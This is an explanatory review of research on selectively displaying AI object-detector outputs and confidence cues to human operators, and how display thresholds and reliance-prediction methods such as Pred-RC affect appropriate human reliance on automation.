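# Selective presentation of AI object detections and its effect on human reliance

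## Detector outputs, operators and the meaning of reliance

An object detector is a computer program that finds things in an image and marks where they are. Automated cars, drones and breast-screening workstations use such programs, and often a person, called the operator, looks at the marks and decides what to do. Selective presentation means showing the operator only some of the AI's output.

Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car as it approaches a busy junction. The detector has marked thirty objects, including parked cars, pedestrians, a cyclist and two traffic lights. A head-up display, which projects graphics into the driver's view of the road, could draw a rectangle around each one. But the driver has only a few seconds to decide whether to take the wheel, which is too little time to look properly at all thirty. If the display shows only six, the designer's choice of which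 six may affect both what the driver notices and whether the driver takes over.

*Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021) describes a display of this kind in a driving simulator. Researchers trained a detector to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic pylons, then projected its results in front of drivers in real time. The display drew rectangles round cars but not round pylons. The researchers intended drivers to learn what the system could not detect from both the presence and the absence of rectangles.

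### What a detector puts out

Each detection consists of a location, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The screen shows the location as a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. The score, usually between 0 and 1, is higher when the detector finds stronger evidence in the image.

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the object is there only if about 80% of the detections with that score are real, and raw scores often don't meet this condition. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) fitted a separate statistical model to turn their AI's confidence into a probability of success. Their AI read distorted characters rather than finding objects. They still showed people the confidence, because it had guided people's decisions better in a pilot. They guessed that the probabilities were bunched too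 tightly near 0 and 100% to be much use.

Nor does the score measure importance. A parked car in full sun might score 0.99 and a child half hidden behind it 0.4.

A detector can miss a real object, or it can raise a false alarm by marking something that is not there. If the junction contains 36 objects and 27 of the 30 detections are real, the detector has made three false alarms and nine misses. If the display shows all 30 boxes, its precision (the share of shown detections that are real) is 27 out of 30, or 90%. Its recall (the share of real objects that are shown) is 27 out of 36, or 75%. If the designer keeps only six boxes, all marking real objects, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 17%, although the detector has not changed.

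People seem to react more to a detector's precision and recall than to how accurately it places its boxes. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) had people count objects in images with the help of boxes. Badly placed boxes had no significant effect on people's accuracy or their trust in the system, but errors of precision and recall affected both. A selective display deliberately lowers recall, so it changes something operators demonstrably react to.

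The effect of hiding a box depends on whether anything besides the person viewing the display uses the detection. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) distinguishes boxes passed to another algorithm from boxes shown to a person. In an automated car, one detection can serve both purposes, so the car can still brake for a cyclist whose box is hidden from the driver. When the AI only advises, as when it marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, a spot whose box is hidden will be missed unless the radiologist finds it unaided.

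### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Much of this literature still uses that definition, and researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as a driver letting the car drive or a radiologist acting on the AI's mark.

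Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but still judge that following it is the best available option. A display that raises scores on trust questionnaires may therefore not change operators' behaviour.

Over-reliance is relying on the AI when it is wrong. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance is failing to rely on the AI when it is right. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

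Counting how often people rely on the AI cannot separate these. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that is right seven times out of ten and a person who follows it seven times out of ten. The table below applies those numbers to four drivers, who each pass ten junctions, letting the car carry on at seven and taking over at three. Every decision has two options, so rejecting a wrong plan yields the right one.

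| Driver | Car right, driver lets it carry on | Car right, driver takes over | Car wrong, driver lets it carry on | Car wrong, driver takes over | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

All four drivers have a reliance rate of 70%, but only driver A relies appropriately throughout. Driver D does worse than the car would alone, since the car gets seven junctions right by itself. A driver who could not tell good plans from bad and took over at random 30% of the time would get 58% of junctions right on average. So if a designer removes twenty-four boxes from the display and drivers still let the car carry on at 70% of junctions, they may nevertheless have gone from relying like driver A to relying like driver D.

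Accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who blindly follow half of this AI's advice and get 50% of decisions right. With one change to the interface, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. Both changes raise accuracy to 60%, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them.

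Schoeffer and colleagues apply "over-reliance" to totals, so a person over-relies by following the AI more often than it is right. By that definition, none of the four drivers over-relies or under-relies. Judged case by case, however, driver D over-relies three times and under-relies three times. The case-by-case sense suits a detector display better because each box concerns one object in one scene.

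Real data show the same gap. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people got no better at catching the AI's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

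### How researchers measure it

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used different behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI at the right times. Thirteen measured over-reliance, while only eight measured under-reliance.

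Raees and Papangelis find three views of reliance behind the individual measures. Ten studies take the traditional view, which judges reliance by the person's final decision. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. However, a decision can match the advice by coincidence. A driver who would have let the car continue anyway has not relied on the detection boxes in any meaningful sense.

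Ten other studies deal with this by asking for two decisions, one before the advice and one after. The method comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They set aside every case where the person's first answer already matched the AI's, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
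- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect operator scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With AI advice alone, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people usually kept their own answers, right or wrong. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its advice, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely changed (69%). The explanations seem to have reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance, but the rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance, and participants did little better than chance without the AI.

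The last two studies in the review take a "dominance" view. They also compare decisions before and after the advice, but they keep the cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, and they assess whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

It is unclear how well this carries over to detector displays. A radiologist can read a scan unaided before looking at the AI's marks, but a driver sees the road and the boxes together and never makes a first decision that could be recorded, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that many real settings have no unaided first step, and that a first answer may anchor the second. The typical task in the review was also simpler, with one loan application or one photograph of a bird and one correct answer. A driver at the junction can, within the same second, rely appropriately on the box round the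 cyclist and inappropriately on the lack of a box round a pylon.

Guo et al. (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for other reasons. It is yes-or-no, and it combines different failures. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or may judge that correctly but apply a decision rule the researcher did not expect, perhaps because the two weigh the outcomes differently. The objection matters in driving, where taking over needlessly does little harm but failing to take over can be fatal. A driver who steps in when the car is 90% likely to cope may therefore be acting sensibly, but the case-by-case count would record under-reliance nine times out of ten.

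### Boxes, silence and attention

An operator responds to the empty parts of a display as well as to the boxes. Meyer drew this distinction for alarms in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on a warning that appears, as when a box lights up round the cyclist and the driver checks or brakes. Meyer and later human-factors researchers use "reliance" to mean skipping precautions because no warning has appeared, as when the driver sees no box on the left and does not look left. The longer name "reliance on silence" distinguishes this response from reliance on the AI in general.

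In an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants kept complying with worthless warnings until the end. A warning was hardest to ignore when it was part of the information they were judging, as a bounding box drawn over the road is.

Reliance on the absence of a detection is harder to observe, because the evidence is something people did not do. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports a possible example. Participants inspected products for faults with an AI's help, and some had a version that could highlight the suspect area. When the AI correctly found no fault, people with that version agreed faster, even though no highlight appeared. The effect was small, and they did not overlook more of the faults that the AI missed, so blind acceptance is an unlikely explanation.

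Selective presentation makes it harder to tell why an object is unmarked. When the display shows every detection, an unmarked pylon is a sign that the detector has not found it. When the designer leaves some detections out, the detector may have missed the pylon, or it may have found the pylon and the display omitted it. The driver in the 2021 simulator could learn what the system tended to miss by noticing which objects were unmarked, but a driver with a selective display can do this only if the rule for omitting detections is clear.

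Showing every detection also has drawbacks. Each box may inform the operator, but it takes some attention from the rest of the scene and adds to workload, the mental effort the task demands, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it. In a simulator study, *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022), highlighting improved drivers' awareness of one car and one pedestrian in light traffic but reduced their awareness of two cars in dense traffic. Averaged over all objects, the benefit of highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance. Operators may also stop noticing a display that is always visible. Fukuchi and Yamada cite an experiment in which people kept over-relying on an AI even with a reliability indicator constantly in view, and corrected themselves only after an extra signal drew their attention.

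### Rules for choosing what to show

Designers have used or proposed five main rules.

- A score threshold shows an item only if its number is high enough, as in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (2021), where a red arrow appears beside another vehicle once the predicted probability that it will change lanes passes a set value.
- Importance to the task keeps the objects that matter for what the operator is doing, which the detector in *Where and What* (2022) approximates by keeping those a driver would look at.
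- Predicted effect on reliance uses a model of the operator to estimate how a given display would change the decision to rely on the AI, the approach of Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *A Trial of Selecting Bounding Boxes to Show While Obtaining Reliance*.
- Disagreement with the operator brings up the AI's output only where it conflicts with what the operator has already decided.
- The operator's request leaves the output hidden until the operator asks for it.

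One way to select detections is to show only those whose confidence score exceeds a cutoff, called the display threshold. This is easy to apply but takes no account of context, so it would drop a half-hidden child with a low score sooner than a parked car with a high one. Selecting by importance avoids that problem in principle but requires information about what the operator intends. In one example from *Where and What*, the driver wanted to turn left and was watching a turning car, but the model selected the cars and traffic lights straight ahead.

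Experiments on selective display also differ in what they hide, so the results of one do not necessarily apply to another. Hiding a detection keeps the operator from learning that the AI found, for example, a pedestrian. Hiding an explanation leaves the AI's claim visible but removes some of the reasons for it. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), for instance, people see whether the AI rates a film review as positive or negative but get only part of its reasoning. A confidence score is a reliance calibration cue, meaning information that helps a person judge whether to rely on the AI. The method in Fukuchi and Yamada's character-reading study withholds only that cue, and Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers also study the display of the score separately in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*.

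A bounding box can serve as advice or as something closer to an explanation, depending on who uses it. For a radiologist, the box is the advice. For the driver at the junction, who has to decide whether to let the car carry on, it is more like an explanation, because it is evidence of what the car has detected and therefore of how far to rely on the car.

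## How a display threshold changes what boxes and silence tell the operator

Raising the display threshold usually makes the remaining boxes more reliable, but it also changes what an operator can conclude from the absence of a box. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how observers detect events from ambiguous evidence, covers both effects.

### Trading false alarms for misses

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the simplest version of the theory. Each observation yields one number, which for a detector is its confidence score. Scenes with a person tend to yield higher numbers than scenes without one, but the numbers for the two kinds of scene form bell curves that overlap. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′. A detector with a d′ of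 0 does no better than chance, and one with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong.

The display draws a box for every detection that scores above the threshold. Because the score distributions for real targets and false detections overlap, raising the threshold removes some true boxes along with the false ones. It does not change d′, the separation between the two distributions, which only a better detector can increase.

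In an invented set of 1,000 drone photographs, 20 show a person. To keep the counting simple, each photograph contains at most one person and gets at most one box.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 19 | 14 |
| False boxes | 100 | 6 |
| Precision | 16% | 70% |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| People in unboxed images | 1 in 881 | 6 in 980 |

Both columns correspond to a d′ of about 3, so they could easily describe the same detector at two thresholds. Raising the threshold hides 99 boxes, of which 94 are false and five are true. This makes a displayed box more than four times as likely to be correct, but it also makes an image without a box more than five times as likely to contain a person.

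The detector's 16% precision mostly reflects how rare people are in these photographs, rather than how good the detector is. It raises a false alarm on only about one empty image in ten, but there are 980 empty images. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives a similar example from airport security. If 1% of bags contain a threat, a scanner that recognises 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags will be right in only 16% of its alarms.

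### How a rational operator would respond

The operator is a second detector, with evidence and a cutoff of their own. In the contingent criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe as the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids, the operator keeps two cutoffs. One is lenient and applies where the aid has signalled. The other is strict and applies where it has not. The best value for either is

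β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

where p is the chance that a person is there, given what the display shows. The operator should report a person when what they see is at least β times as likely with a person present as without one.

Suppose the two errors are equally bad. With no display, p is 2% and β is 49, so the operator needs strong evidence. Under the low threshold, a box lowers β to about 5, and the absence of a box raises it to 880. Under the high threshold, β is 162 for an unboxed image and about 0.4 for a boxed one, so the operator should accept a box unless what they see in the image counts against it by more than two to one. Raising the threshold should therefore make an operator more ready to accept a box and to suspect an image without one.

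If missing a person is 100 times as bad as a false report, all of these figures are divided by 100, and β for an unboxed image under the high threshold is 1.6. Fairly weak evidence would then justify a report.

The calculation assumes that the operator and the detector make unrelated mistakes. But both may well miss a small figure in deep shadow, in which case a second look at the unboxed images would find fewer people than calculated.

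People move their cutoffs in the right direction, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants performed most like the two least efficient of seven models of how two decision makers might combine their judgements. The students in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* also adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was, although their performance improved with practice.

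### Whether compliance and reliance on silence are independent

On this account, compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance on silence should depend only on the share of unmarked places that are empty (the negative predictive value). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) make both predictions in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. An operator who keeps seeing false boxes has good reason to check boxes more carefully, but no reason to search the unmarked areas any harder.

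In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group worked unaided. The other three each had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice; one group's aid was perfect, another's was prone to false alarms and the third's was prone to misses. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but announced only eight of the failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

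Misses seemed to affect only students' reliance on the aid's silence. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alarm, students responded as quickly (0.37 seconds) as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). False alarms affected reliance on both alarms and silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent, apparently because they were still watching the gauge, even though this aid never missed a failure. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid (d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

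Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts on 72 trials and the perfect one on 40, so the extra interruptions alone may have disturbed the steering. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and may lead people to think the aid is generally unreliable. Or the students may have been glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alarm.

Wiczorek and colleagues removed the first two differences. Their 60 students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each grid they saw either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue, and after answering they learned whether they had been right. In two conditions, green cues were correct 90% of the time and only the accuracy of the red cues differed. When red cues were correct 95% of the time, students relied on the green ones. When red cues were correct only 75% of the time, there was no sign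 that students used the green ones at all. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones, though with about 15 students per condition a modest effect could have gone undetected. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on its "all clear".

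If operators treat bounding boxes the same way, a higher threshold will make them rely more on silence when they should rely on it less. Precision rises, so operators trust the whole system more and search unmarked areas less, even though those areas have become more likely to contain something. This inference is uncertain because an unmarked stretch of road, unlike a green cue, is not an explicit message.

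In a simulated baggage-screening task, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found that people reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, regardless of which way a points system had biased their own responses. The meta-analysis *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022) pooled 68 data points from eight records on people who followed an aid blindly. These people followed alarms more as precision rose and silence more as the negative predictive value rose, and they adjusted their response to silence more than their response to alarms. This suggests that operators can respond to a change in how reliable silence is, at least when they have some way of learning about it.

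Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, doubts that false alarms are worse than misses in every setting. Most of the experiments behind that belief used difficult detection tasks, in which people could easily fail to notice a miss. An earlier study that Müller cites compared easy misses with easy false alarms and found that they affected trust similarly. The consequences also differ, since a false alarm may delay a train while a miss may kill someone. When a system leaves a pedestrian in plain view unmarked, any driver can see the error, and experiments that leave targets unmarked directly test how people react to such errors.

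### When hiding boxes helps people find more

Suppose the operators searching the drone photographs grow tired of false boxes, and accept only 70% of the true boxes under the low threshold but 95% under the high one. They find 13.3 people through the boxes at either setting (70% of 19, or 95% of 14), because their greater confidence in each box exactly offsets having fewer boxes.

Any advantage must therefore come from the unboxed images. If operators find half of the people in those, they add 0.5 under the low threshold and 3 under the high one, for totals of 13.8 and 16.3. If they stop searching unboxed images, both totals are 13.3 and the gain from hiding boxes disappears. The high threshold could even do slightly worse, at 13.3 against 13.8, if operators with the low threshold keep searching because they distrust the system while those with the high threshold stop because nearly every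 box they see is right. When low-threshold operators keep searching, the high threshold does better only if its operators find more than one in twelve of the people in their unboxed images.

The search also adds a lot of work. To find those three extra people, an operator has to look through the 980 unboxed images, which means viewing all 1,000. With the low threshold, an operator who looks only at boxed images views 119. If that operator were careful enough to accept 90% of the true boxes, they would find 17.1 people, more than they would find with the high threshold even after searching the unboxed images.

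So the case for a higher threshold depends heavily on how much false boxes reduce operators' willingness to accept true ones. The drop to 70% is assumed and may be too pessimistic. In the gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, compared with 100% in the miss-prone group, although they took longer to do so. But 56% of that aid's alarms were real, so the result is weak evidence about a display where only 16% of boxes are real. These totals also leave out the time operators spend dismissing 100 false boxes and the harm done when they accept one.

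### Which errors people correct more easily

A designer who has to accept some errors might prefer the kind that people can fix with less effort. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested this in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* with people who mark faces in video so that software can blur them. Recall matters most in this work, because one unmarked face in a single frame can identify someone throughout the video.

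In pilot sessions, the researchers saw that annotators could remove a false face in two clicks, even if its box ran through hundreds of frames. Adding a missing face meant drawing a box and adjusting it as the face moved, so the work grew with the number of frames. The researchers expected annotators to do better with a "zealous" AI, which suggests many faces and leaves people to delete the wrong ones, than with a "restrained" AI, which suggests only those it is confident about.

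Seventy-eight professional annotators worked in three groups of 26, one with the zealous AI, one with the restrained AI and one with no AI. All three groups marked faces in the same 24 30-second clips. Both AIs used the same face detector, but the zealous one kept detections with a confidence of at least 0.01, while the restrained one required at least 0.8. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number.

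| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI's boxes before correction | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 after the annotators' work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per clip | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Annotators with the zealous AI started with worse boxes but matched the restrained group's F1 in 20% less time, and their recall was significantly higher. The time saving came from clips with two or more faces at once. On clips with about one face, the three groups took similar times. The zealous AI improved novices' speed and recall, whereas the restrained AI clearly helped only the more experienced annotators.

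The experiment does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the two AIs also used different software to link boxes from frame to frame. The researchers designed the zealous AI's version to avoid what annotators found tiresome. It kept one box from each cluster of overlapping ones and dropped any face that lasted fewer than ten frames, since short-lived boxes were mostly false and interrupted people's work. The zealous AI therefore also selected which boxes to show, based partly on how disruptive they would be. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 without this filtering would have produced a much messier display. The researchers also tried labelling boxes "certain" or "uncertain" in pilot sessions, but dropped the labels because they confused annotators and complicated the task.

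The result applies to tasks like this one, where people must inspect every frame and can spend 45 minutes on half a minute of video. A driver doesn't have time to delete false boxes, and deleting one after it has caused needless braking wouldn't undo the harm. Xu and colleagues say that tasks where false alarms are harder to correct could need the opposite design.

### Errors that operators never see

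Operators learn more about false boxes than about hidden detections. When they check a false box, they usually see that nothing is there, but a hidden detection leaves them no box to check. After enough photographs, operators with the high threshold will have a fair idea that about 70% of boxes are right, but they will learn about the six unmarked people only by finding them or by suffering the consequences of missing them.

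This problem tends not to show up in laboratory experiments. The students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, but they expected misses, the aid missed 32 of 40 failures, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. An operator who gets no feedback, and whose 980 unboxed images contain only six people, has much less reason to keep looking.

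After Xu and colleagues took the AI away, all three groups marked 12 new clips by hand, and the results hint at the longer-term effect. Annotators who had spent two to three weeks with the restrained AI were slower than both other groups and had lower recall than the group that had used the zealous AI. The researchers suspect that these annotators had come to regard the restrained AI's incomplete marking as good enough. They also blame the restrained AI's face-linking software, which its makers had not designed for human correction. The experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

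Designers can tell operators how reliable the detector's silence is instead of leaving them to find out. Du and colleagues found that the form of this information matters. Their 60 participants steered simulated drones and checked the drones' photographs for people, helped by a detector that called "Danger" or stayed silent. Some participants learned how often the detector was right when it called and when it stayed silent. Others learned its overall success rate, and the rest learned the share of real threats it caught and of empty scenes it correctly passed. The first two kinds of information led to more appropriate reliance and higher scores than the third. People have to combine the third kind with how common threats are, which most find very hard. For the high threshold in the example, "six in every 980 unmarked images contain a person" would probably help an operator more than "the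 detector marks 70% of people". Researchers studying optimal disclosure also ask which answers an AI should withhold.

Measuring those rates requires someone to look at what the display has hidden. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to do this for cyber-security alerts on a submarine. Their system would estimate how busy the crew is from signs such as depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. When the crew had little attention to spare, it would handle more of the low-value alerts alone. The researchers recognise that this could teach operators to approve whatever the system does, so they require two features. The system must keep every alert it handled alone, so a reviewer can later inspect the decision to hide it, and it must periodically force a person to review a sample. They report no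 trial of either feature and describe their central claim, that data about the submarine's surroundings can predict when human review will deteriorate, as a hypothesis.

The same idea would be easy to apply to object detection, since the detector has already produced the boxes that the threshold hides. In the drone example, the log would contain 99 hidden boxes, five of them marking real people. A reviewer who drew 20 of these boxes at random would find one person on average, though about a third of samples would contain none. A reviewer drawing from the unboxed images instead would need about 160 images to find one person. The log would still omit one of the 20 people, who had no box even at the low threshold. A reviewer could find that miss only by searching images in which the detector had marked nothing.

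## Choosing boxes by predicting the operator's reliance

A display threshold hides the same boxes from everyone. But a driver who has watched the car handle fifty junctions and one who has just watched it brake for a shadow probably need to see different things at the next junction. Some researchers have therefore tried to choose what to show based on the operator's behaviour, first with confidence scores and other reliance calibration cues, and later with bounding boxes.

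### Giving a cue after the operator has gone wrong

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) explains how people can get stuck in a bad habit with an AI. They revise their view of it only when they get new evidence, but they may have to change what they are doing to get any. For instance, someone who always does the work by hand never sees the AI succeed.

Okamura and Seiji Yamada designed a method to break such habits. It treats the work as a series of choices between letting the AI do a task and doing it by hand, and compares how well each would perform. People over-rely when they keep choosing the AI although their own chances are better, and under-rely when they keep working by hand although the AI's chances are better. (Okamura calls these over-trust and under-trust, although the method observes only behaviour.) When the system detects either pattern, it gives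 the person a cue to reconsider.

Okamura tested the method in three online experiments with a simulated drone. In the first, participants checked the drone's pictures of a road for potholes, either with automatic inspection or by eye, and bad weather made the automatic inspection unreliable. As mentioned earlier, participants kept over-relying on it even with a reliability indicator constantly in view, but the extra cues, of which Okamura tried four types, did change their behaviour. In the second experiment, the conditions switched twice, so participants who had settled into one habit had to drop it and later take it up again. The cues worked for both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the third, participants navigated a semi-autonomous drone along a course, and the method worked again. This result matters for driving, where people make decisions continuously rather than being asked for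 one choice at a time.

The drawback is that the system has to wait for a pattern of wrong choices. A few mistakes are tolerable in pothole inspection, but a driver who lets the car carry on at a junction it cannot handle may crash the first time, so a cue that depends on past mistakes could come too late.

### Predicting what a cue will do

Fukuchi and Yamada object instead that the method only counts wrong choices, ignoring which tasks the AI failed on and which cues the person has already had. Someone who has seen the AI fail on one kind of image will probably doubt it more on similar images than on different ones. Fukuchi and Yamada's alternative, Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator), is the character-reading method described earlier. It tries to anticipate the wrong choice, and its cue is the AI's confidence score.

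Before each task, Pred-RC makes two predictions: the chance that the person will hand the task to the AI if they see the cue, and the chance if they don't. It then works out how far each prediction lies from the AI's chance of success:

gap = | predicted chance of delegating − AI's chance of success |

It shows the cue if

gap without the cue − gap with the cue > threshold

The table shows one case from the experiment.

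| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the person delegates | 34.9% | 65.7% |
| AI's chance of success | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Gap | 50.5 points | 19.7 points |

Pred-RC predicted that the cue would narrow the gap by 30.8 points, so it showed the cue. The person saw a confidence of 0.63 and handed the image to the AI, which read it correctly.

The same rule can also make people rely less on the AI. If the AI will probably fail, showing a low confidence score brings the predicted reliance closer to the AI's low probability of success. A cue that would only confirm what the person already expects hardly changes the gap between the two, so Pred-RC leaves it out. One participant saw a confidence score of 0.89 on the first image and delegated it, then delegated the next three, which looked similar, without any cue. The AI read all four correctly. The next two images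 were of kinds the AI had never learned to read. Pred-RC showed scores of 0.09 and 0.21, and the participant read both images without the AI. Fukuchi and Yamada caution that accounts like this are after-the-fact interpretations.

The higher the threshold, the fewer cues the system shows. At zero, it shows every cue that should help, however slightly, while a threshold of 40 points would have hidden the cue in the table. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, with "less than", but this is almost certainly a misprint. With "less than", a high threshold would let nearly every cue through, whereas according to the accompanying text, raising the threshold leaves out more cues, and a threshold of zero leaves out a cue only when the person should do better without it.

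Fukuchi and Yamada's reliance model makes the predictions using a Transformer, a neural network that relates each item in a sequence to the others. For every earlier task, the model receives the image, the cue (or a marker for its absence), the person's choice and the outcome. To predict the next choice, the system runs the model twice on the same history, once with the cue and once without it. During training, the penalty for each prediction was −log(r) if the person had delegated the task and −log(1 − r) if they had not, where r is the predicted chance of delegating. Confident mistakes therefore received much larger penalties than hesitant ones. When someone did the task by hand, the penalty was 3.0 for a prediction of 95% and 0.9 for a prediction of 60%.

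A reliance model can also start from a psychological theory. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making, to predict when people will obtain and rely on an automated assistant while searching images in a drone interface. The model also estimates how reliable the assistant seems, and its estimates resembled people's own ratings. A designer can inspect these estimates directly, which is harder with a Transformer.

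### Testing Pred-RC on distorted characters

Fukuchi and Yamada's participants read CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from bots. For each of 60 images, they either typed the five characters themselves or handed the image to the AI, whose answer they could see but not edit. The images came from four collections. The researchers had trained the AI on two of these, and it read 90.0% of the images in one and 59.8% in the other. It could read none in the remaining two. They mixed the collections so that the AI was right half the time overall.

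To train the reliance model, the researchers recruited 250 people online and kept the 151 who passed a comprehension check. Each saw confidence scores on 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the images, chosen at random. On data held out from training, the model predicted 81.6% of choices correctly. This figure slightly overstates its accuracy because it was the best result from 50 rounds of training. Fukuchi and Yamada report no comparison with a simpler predictor. A model given only the collection each image came from might have done fairly well, since many participants said they had based their choices on visual features such as a blue background.

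Fukuchi and Yamada then tested Pred-RC by having it choose the cues for 52 new people doing the same task. They varied the threshold so that some people saw many cues and others few. They scored each person's delegation with an F-score and compared the results with those of people who had seen random cues. Scores fell as the number of cues fell when the cues were random, but stayed about level when Pred-RC chose them. This interaction between the selection method and the number of cues was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained.

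The random-cue group was the same 151 people who had supplied the training data, so the researchers did not assign participants to the two methods at random. Women made up 40% of the random-cue group and 27% of the Pred-RC group, and the average ages were 47.5 and 43.3. If one group was simply better at the task, it should score higher at every number of cues. That would not easily explain why one group's scores fell with fewer cues while the other's stayed level. But people who quickly work out what the AI can read will need fewer cues, and the Pred-RC group may have included more of them.

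Pred-RC did not always work well. In the table's example, the AI could not read any of the first four images, but Pred-RC gave no cue. The person delegated the first three, watched the AI fail each time, and typed the fourth by hand. The AI could have read the fifth, but the person had apparently stopped trusting it and typed that one by hand too. The reliance model had predicted a 96.2% chance that the person would delegate the fifth image with a cue and a 95.6% chance without one, a difference too small for Pred-RC to give a cue. The first cue appeared on the sixth image.

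Fukuchi and Yamada give two reasons. They had set a high threshold for this person, aiming to show cues on only 20% of images. The model may also have given too much weight to the blue background of one collection, because the AI read those images well and most people delegated them to it.

The way the model records outcomes may have contributed. When a person types the answer, the model's input shows whether it matched the AI's answer. When the AI does the task, the entry is the same whether the AI was right or wrong, because the system doesn't have the correct answer. The three failures this person watched were therefore not directly recorded in the model's input. A car's software may similarly have no record of a mistake that has just alarmed the driver.

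### What the delegation score rewards

The F-score measures whether people delegated the images that the AI could read, not how many images the person and the AI got right between them. These measures can differ a great deal.

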